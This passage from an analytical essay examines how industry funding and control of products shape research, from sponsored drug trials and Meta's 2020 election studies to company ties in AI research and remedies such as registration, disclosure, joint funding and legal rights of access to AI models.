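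Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. Better products can't easily explain this, because a superior drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that some authors described their results too generously. Lesser and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests were associated with biased conclusions but their other competing interests were not. They argue that scientists' personal biases tend to cancel out across a field, whereas financial interests all push in the same direction.

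The funding effect isn't universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies and found larger benefits in those that industry had not funded. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials may want a cautious estimate. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored papers drew conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

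### How Meta's 2020 election studies worked

A university can usually buy a drug and test it without the manufacturer's help, but researchers who want to change what thousands of people see on Facebook generally need the cooperation of its owner, Meta. In 2020 Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the US presidential election. This arrangement is the closest precedent for privileged access to AI models, because Meta controlled the money, the data and the product.

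The academics came from an existing network. The founders of Social Science One, a program that connects companies with researchers, recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta. The two then invited other members of the program, and nearly all accepted, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Some of the academics were longtime critics of Meta, which counts against the view that the company had already vetted them.

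Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. They chose the questions and study designs, which Meta could reject only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text, and Meta could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. OpenAI gave the safety evaluator Transluce weaker publication rights in 2026, since Transluce can't publish results about internal models.

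Meta kept the raw data about individual users. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they couldn't analyze the data on their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to get raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team refused to do this because it would have created a financial tie, so they had to rely on Meta's researchers to run the analyses.

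Social Science One, an earlier project, had shown why raw data matters. Its researchers waited almost two years for a Facebook dataset, then learned after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that the omission was deliberate. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the mistake earlier because they couldn't compare the data with any other source.

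### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's official observer. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews with the project's researchers and staff, and spoke to research funders and outside academics. He wrote that the research was independent, but that "it was independence by permission from Meta". He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future work, a verdict he discusses at length with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

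Wagner's examples show how a company can influence research without changing a result. Academics on one paper asked for data on which users followed each other, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used another kind of network data, which the team on a different paper had. This may have been a misunderstanding. But former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more, so outsiders couldn't ask for data they didn't know existed.

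Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The academics had their own reasons to agree, since experiments are also quicker to analyze and easier to publish in leading journals. As a result, the first headlines were mostly good for Meta, and a paper describing Facebook's whole information system came later.

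The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In the experiments, the researchers changed consenting users' feeds, for example by showing posts in reverse chronological order or removing reshared posts. The changes greatly affected what people saw but did not change their political attitudes, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

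Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented the papers as part of a growing body of research showing "little evidence" that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal, saying that no serious researcher blamed social media alone and that three months around an election was a poor time to look for a fall in polarization. Clegg's statement would have appeared before the papers if Stroud and Tucker had not objected. Their contract protected the text of their papers but did not stop Meta from interpreting them publicly.

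Meta emphasized in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full independence and were not paid. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Munger agreed with Wagner that the work was good, but joked that "independent" appeared 18 times in Meta's press release.

### The temporary changes to Facebook's feed

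Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they have the results. Members of the Meta project did this and cited it as assurance that they had not hidden results. But preregistration bound only the researchers, and Meta could still change Facebook during the study.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the experiment on chronological feeds from September 24 to December 23, 2020. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in Facebook's normal algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed, which the paper did not report. Many of them were meant to limit false claims about voter fraud after the November 3 election.

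Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Meta dataset to estimate their effect. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the normal feed averaged 59.1. If the 24% drop applied to the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the normal feed without the changes would have averaged

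59.1 ÷ (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) ≈ 68.

Facebook's ordinary algorithm would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the gap would have been about 32% instead of the published 41%. This estimate assumes that the temporary changes caused the whole drop, that they did not affect the chronological feed, and that both datasets measure the same thing, which is only roughly true.

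The effect on the polarization finding is harder to estimate, because the experiment cannot be repeated under the conditions of the 2020 election. It may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm version of Facebook, in which case it could have missed harm from the ordinary version.

Guess and colleagues had written in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The caveat was fair, but readers could not tell from it that the system had changed during the study. According to Columbia Journalism Review, several of the researchers and Wagner had said in 2023 that Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. That may well be true, but a company can still affect a result by changing its product for unrelated reasons. *Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside Thorp and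 Vinson's editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024). The journal's editors wanted to add a more prominent caveat to the original conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the changes secret and compare them to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone measures its pollution. The comparison goes too far if it implies that Meta meant to fool the researchers. Meta had an obvious reason to act after a disputed election, and *The New York Times* reported on some of the changes. But the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows it is being studied could improve its product while the study runs.

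### Industry ties in AI research

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share rose to more than a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of the papers had no academic authors, so companies rarely publish alone.

Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. They therefore count a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar the same as one that ranks Google's model first. They say a conflict isn't necessarily a problem, and they did not test whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

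*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined funding statements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged money from companies. The true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to mention funding and may not count free computing or model access as funding.

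Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with none. This kind of influence doesn't require bias. Researchers who have never taken Meta's money cite PyTorch, its free machine-learning library, because it is useful to them. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more than the average paper does. This is weak evidence of a closed industry network, since papers with other funding and papers with none favored their own kind even more.

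These figures show how common the ties are, not whether they produce a funding effect. To test for one, researchers could have people rate papers' conclusions without knowing who funded them, as Lesser and colleagues did. AI research also allows a better test, because many papers compare several companies' models. Suppose Google-funded papers score a Google model 4 points above a Meta model on average, while Meta-funded papers comparing the same two models score Google's 1 point below Meta's. The models' quality could not explain the 5-point difference, which would have to come from the choice of tasks, how the researchers ran the tests, or which results they published.

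### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) summarizes the comparison. Abdalla and Abdalla asked readers to imagine that tobacco companies provided most of the funding for the world's largest health policy conference, and funded many of its speakers. The imagined conference had more than 10,000 researchers and covered many topics, including tobacco's harms. They found that a large majority of the computer science professors they studied had at some time worked for a large technology company or received funding from one.

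The comparison is useful for understanding methods of influence, because the tobacco industry's strategies don't depend on what an industry sells. The European Environment Agency lists these strategies as funding favorable research, suppressing or attacking unfavorable research, changing scientific standards, and taking the industry's own interpretation directly to the press and policymakers.

The comparison with tobacco is a weaker guide to what AI researchers will conclude. Health researchers studied tobacco mainly to learn what it did to people, whereas many computer scientists work with companies to build AI. A professor who once had a Google fellowship to design faster chips has little reason to defend the company's chatbot. Cigarettes also offer few benefits to weigh against their harms, so a favorable review of passive smoking was a clearer warning sign of bias than a favorable review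 of an AI model. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures are therefore most worrying for research on AI's risks and regulation. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an analysis of papers on ethics and society in leading journals, which found that 59% had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

Casper and colleagues describe an article in which seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of the researchers, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not list. A note was later added that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. Readers had a right to know that future rules might affect some of the authors' companies. The argument still has to be judged on its merits, and many people without such ties agree with it.

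### Bak-Coleman and colleagues' broader case

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (October 2025) makes the broadest case that technology companies distort research on their products. It relies on examples, so it can show that distortion happens but not how often.

Its most instructive examples concern study design. When Twitter's researchers tested whether notes from users reduce the spread of false posts, they measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Most sharing happens earlier, so the notes could work well on that measure and still do little to reduce total sharing. In a newer project, Meta is giving four laboratories data about its teenage users but not the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that teenagers unhappy with their bodies saw more content related to eating disorders (10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for others). Independent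 researchers can't check this without seeing the posts.

One of the paper's criticisms is less convincing. In an experiment from the 2020 project, people who left Facebook before the election were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015 but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast this correction with a 2010 paper in which Meta researchers accepted a looser standard for evidence that Facebook improves well-being. But the correction is good practice, and two papers by different teams 14 years apart are poor evidence of a deliberate double standard.

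### Which remedies work when the company controls the product

Medicine adopted trial registers in response to misleading research reports. A public record made before a trial starts lets outsiders see when researchers change their main question or never publish. But registration doesn't make the question or comparator fair. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 90% of industry-sponsored trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one. Publishing a plan clearly doesn't prevent favorable results, but highly cited trials tend to be successful, so these figures can't show how registration affects ordinary research.

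Registration is weaker still when the company controls the product. A developer can test a model privately and register a study only after it knows the answer. It can also change the model midway through a study, as OpenAI did days before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. A register of AI studies would also need to record a fixed model version and a dated list of every change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would also require companies to disclose the experiments they run on people, which would at least show how many they never publish.

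Disclosure rules let readers give a study less weight, but they don't change who gets money or data. They also depend on authors following them, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers whose authors acknowledged industry funding and then declared no competing interests. In language technology, the main professional association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts in conference papers. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a statement or checkbox at submission. This would take almost no effort and would make it much easier to study the funding effect in AI. It should also cover free accounts and early access, since they can be worth more than a grant.

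Jointly funded institutes go further because their funders don't choose the researchers. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have funded together since 1980 to study air pollution. The institute chooses the researchers and publishes their findings, so a carmaker can't punish a scientist for an unwelcome result by withholding the next grant. The proposed pooled fund for AI evaluators is based on the same idea.

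But nobody can study an unreleased AI model without its developer's cooperation, whereas a scientist can measure city air without asking a carmaker. The Meta project shows that independent funding isn't enough. Its academics took no payment from the company but still depended on it for data, permission to run experiments and a stable product. An institute for AI would need a right to access the models, or developers could prevent its researchers from studying them, however well funded the institute was.

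| Remedy | What it achieves | What a company that controls the product can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Reveals changed plans and missing results | Test privately first, or change the product during the study |
| Disclosure | Lets readers discount a study | Choose who gets money and data |
| Joint funding | Stops the company from choosing or dropping researchers through grants | Refuse access, or limit it |
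| Legal right of access | Lets researchers work without permission | Supply incomplete data that nobody can check |

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give researchers data. It is an attempt to create a legal right of access, and its effectiveness is still uncertain. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards decide who gets sensitive data, and that researchers use it in secure rooms so that companies can no longer cite privacy as a reason to choose the researchers themselves. For AI, outside auditors would also need to check that the model in the secure room is the one the company uses.

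The need for such rules depends on how the model is made available. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it for years, so registration, disclosure and independent funding can work about as well as they do for a drug. A model sold through a company's servers is harder to study because the company can change it or close a researcher's account. If a model is used only inside the company, these measures can do little unless the developer is required to give researchers access.
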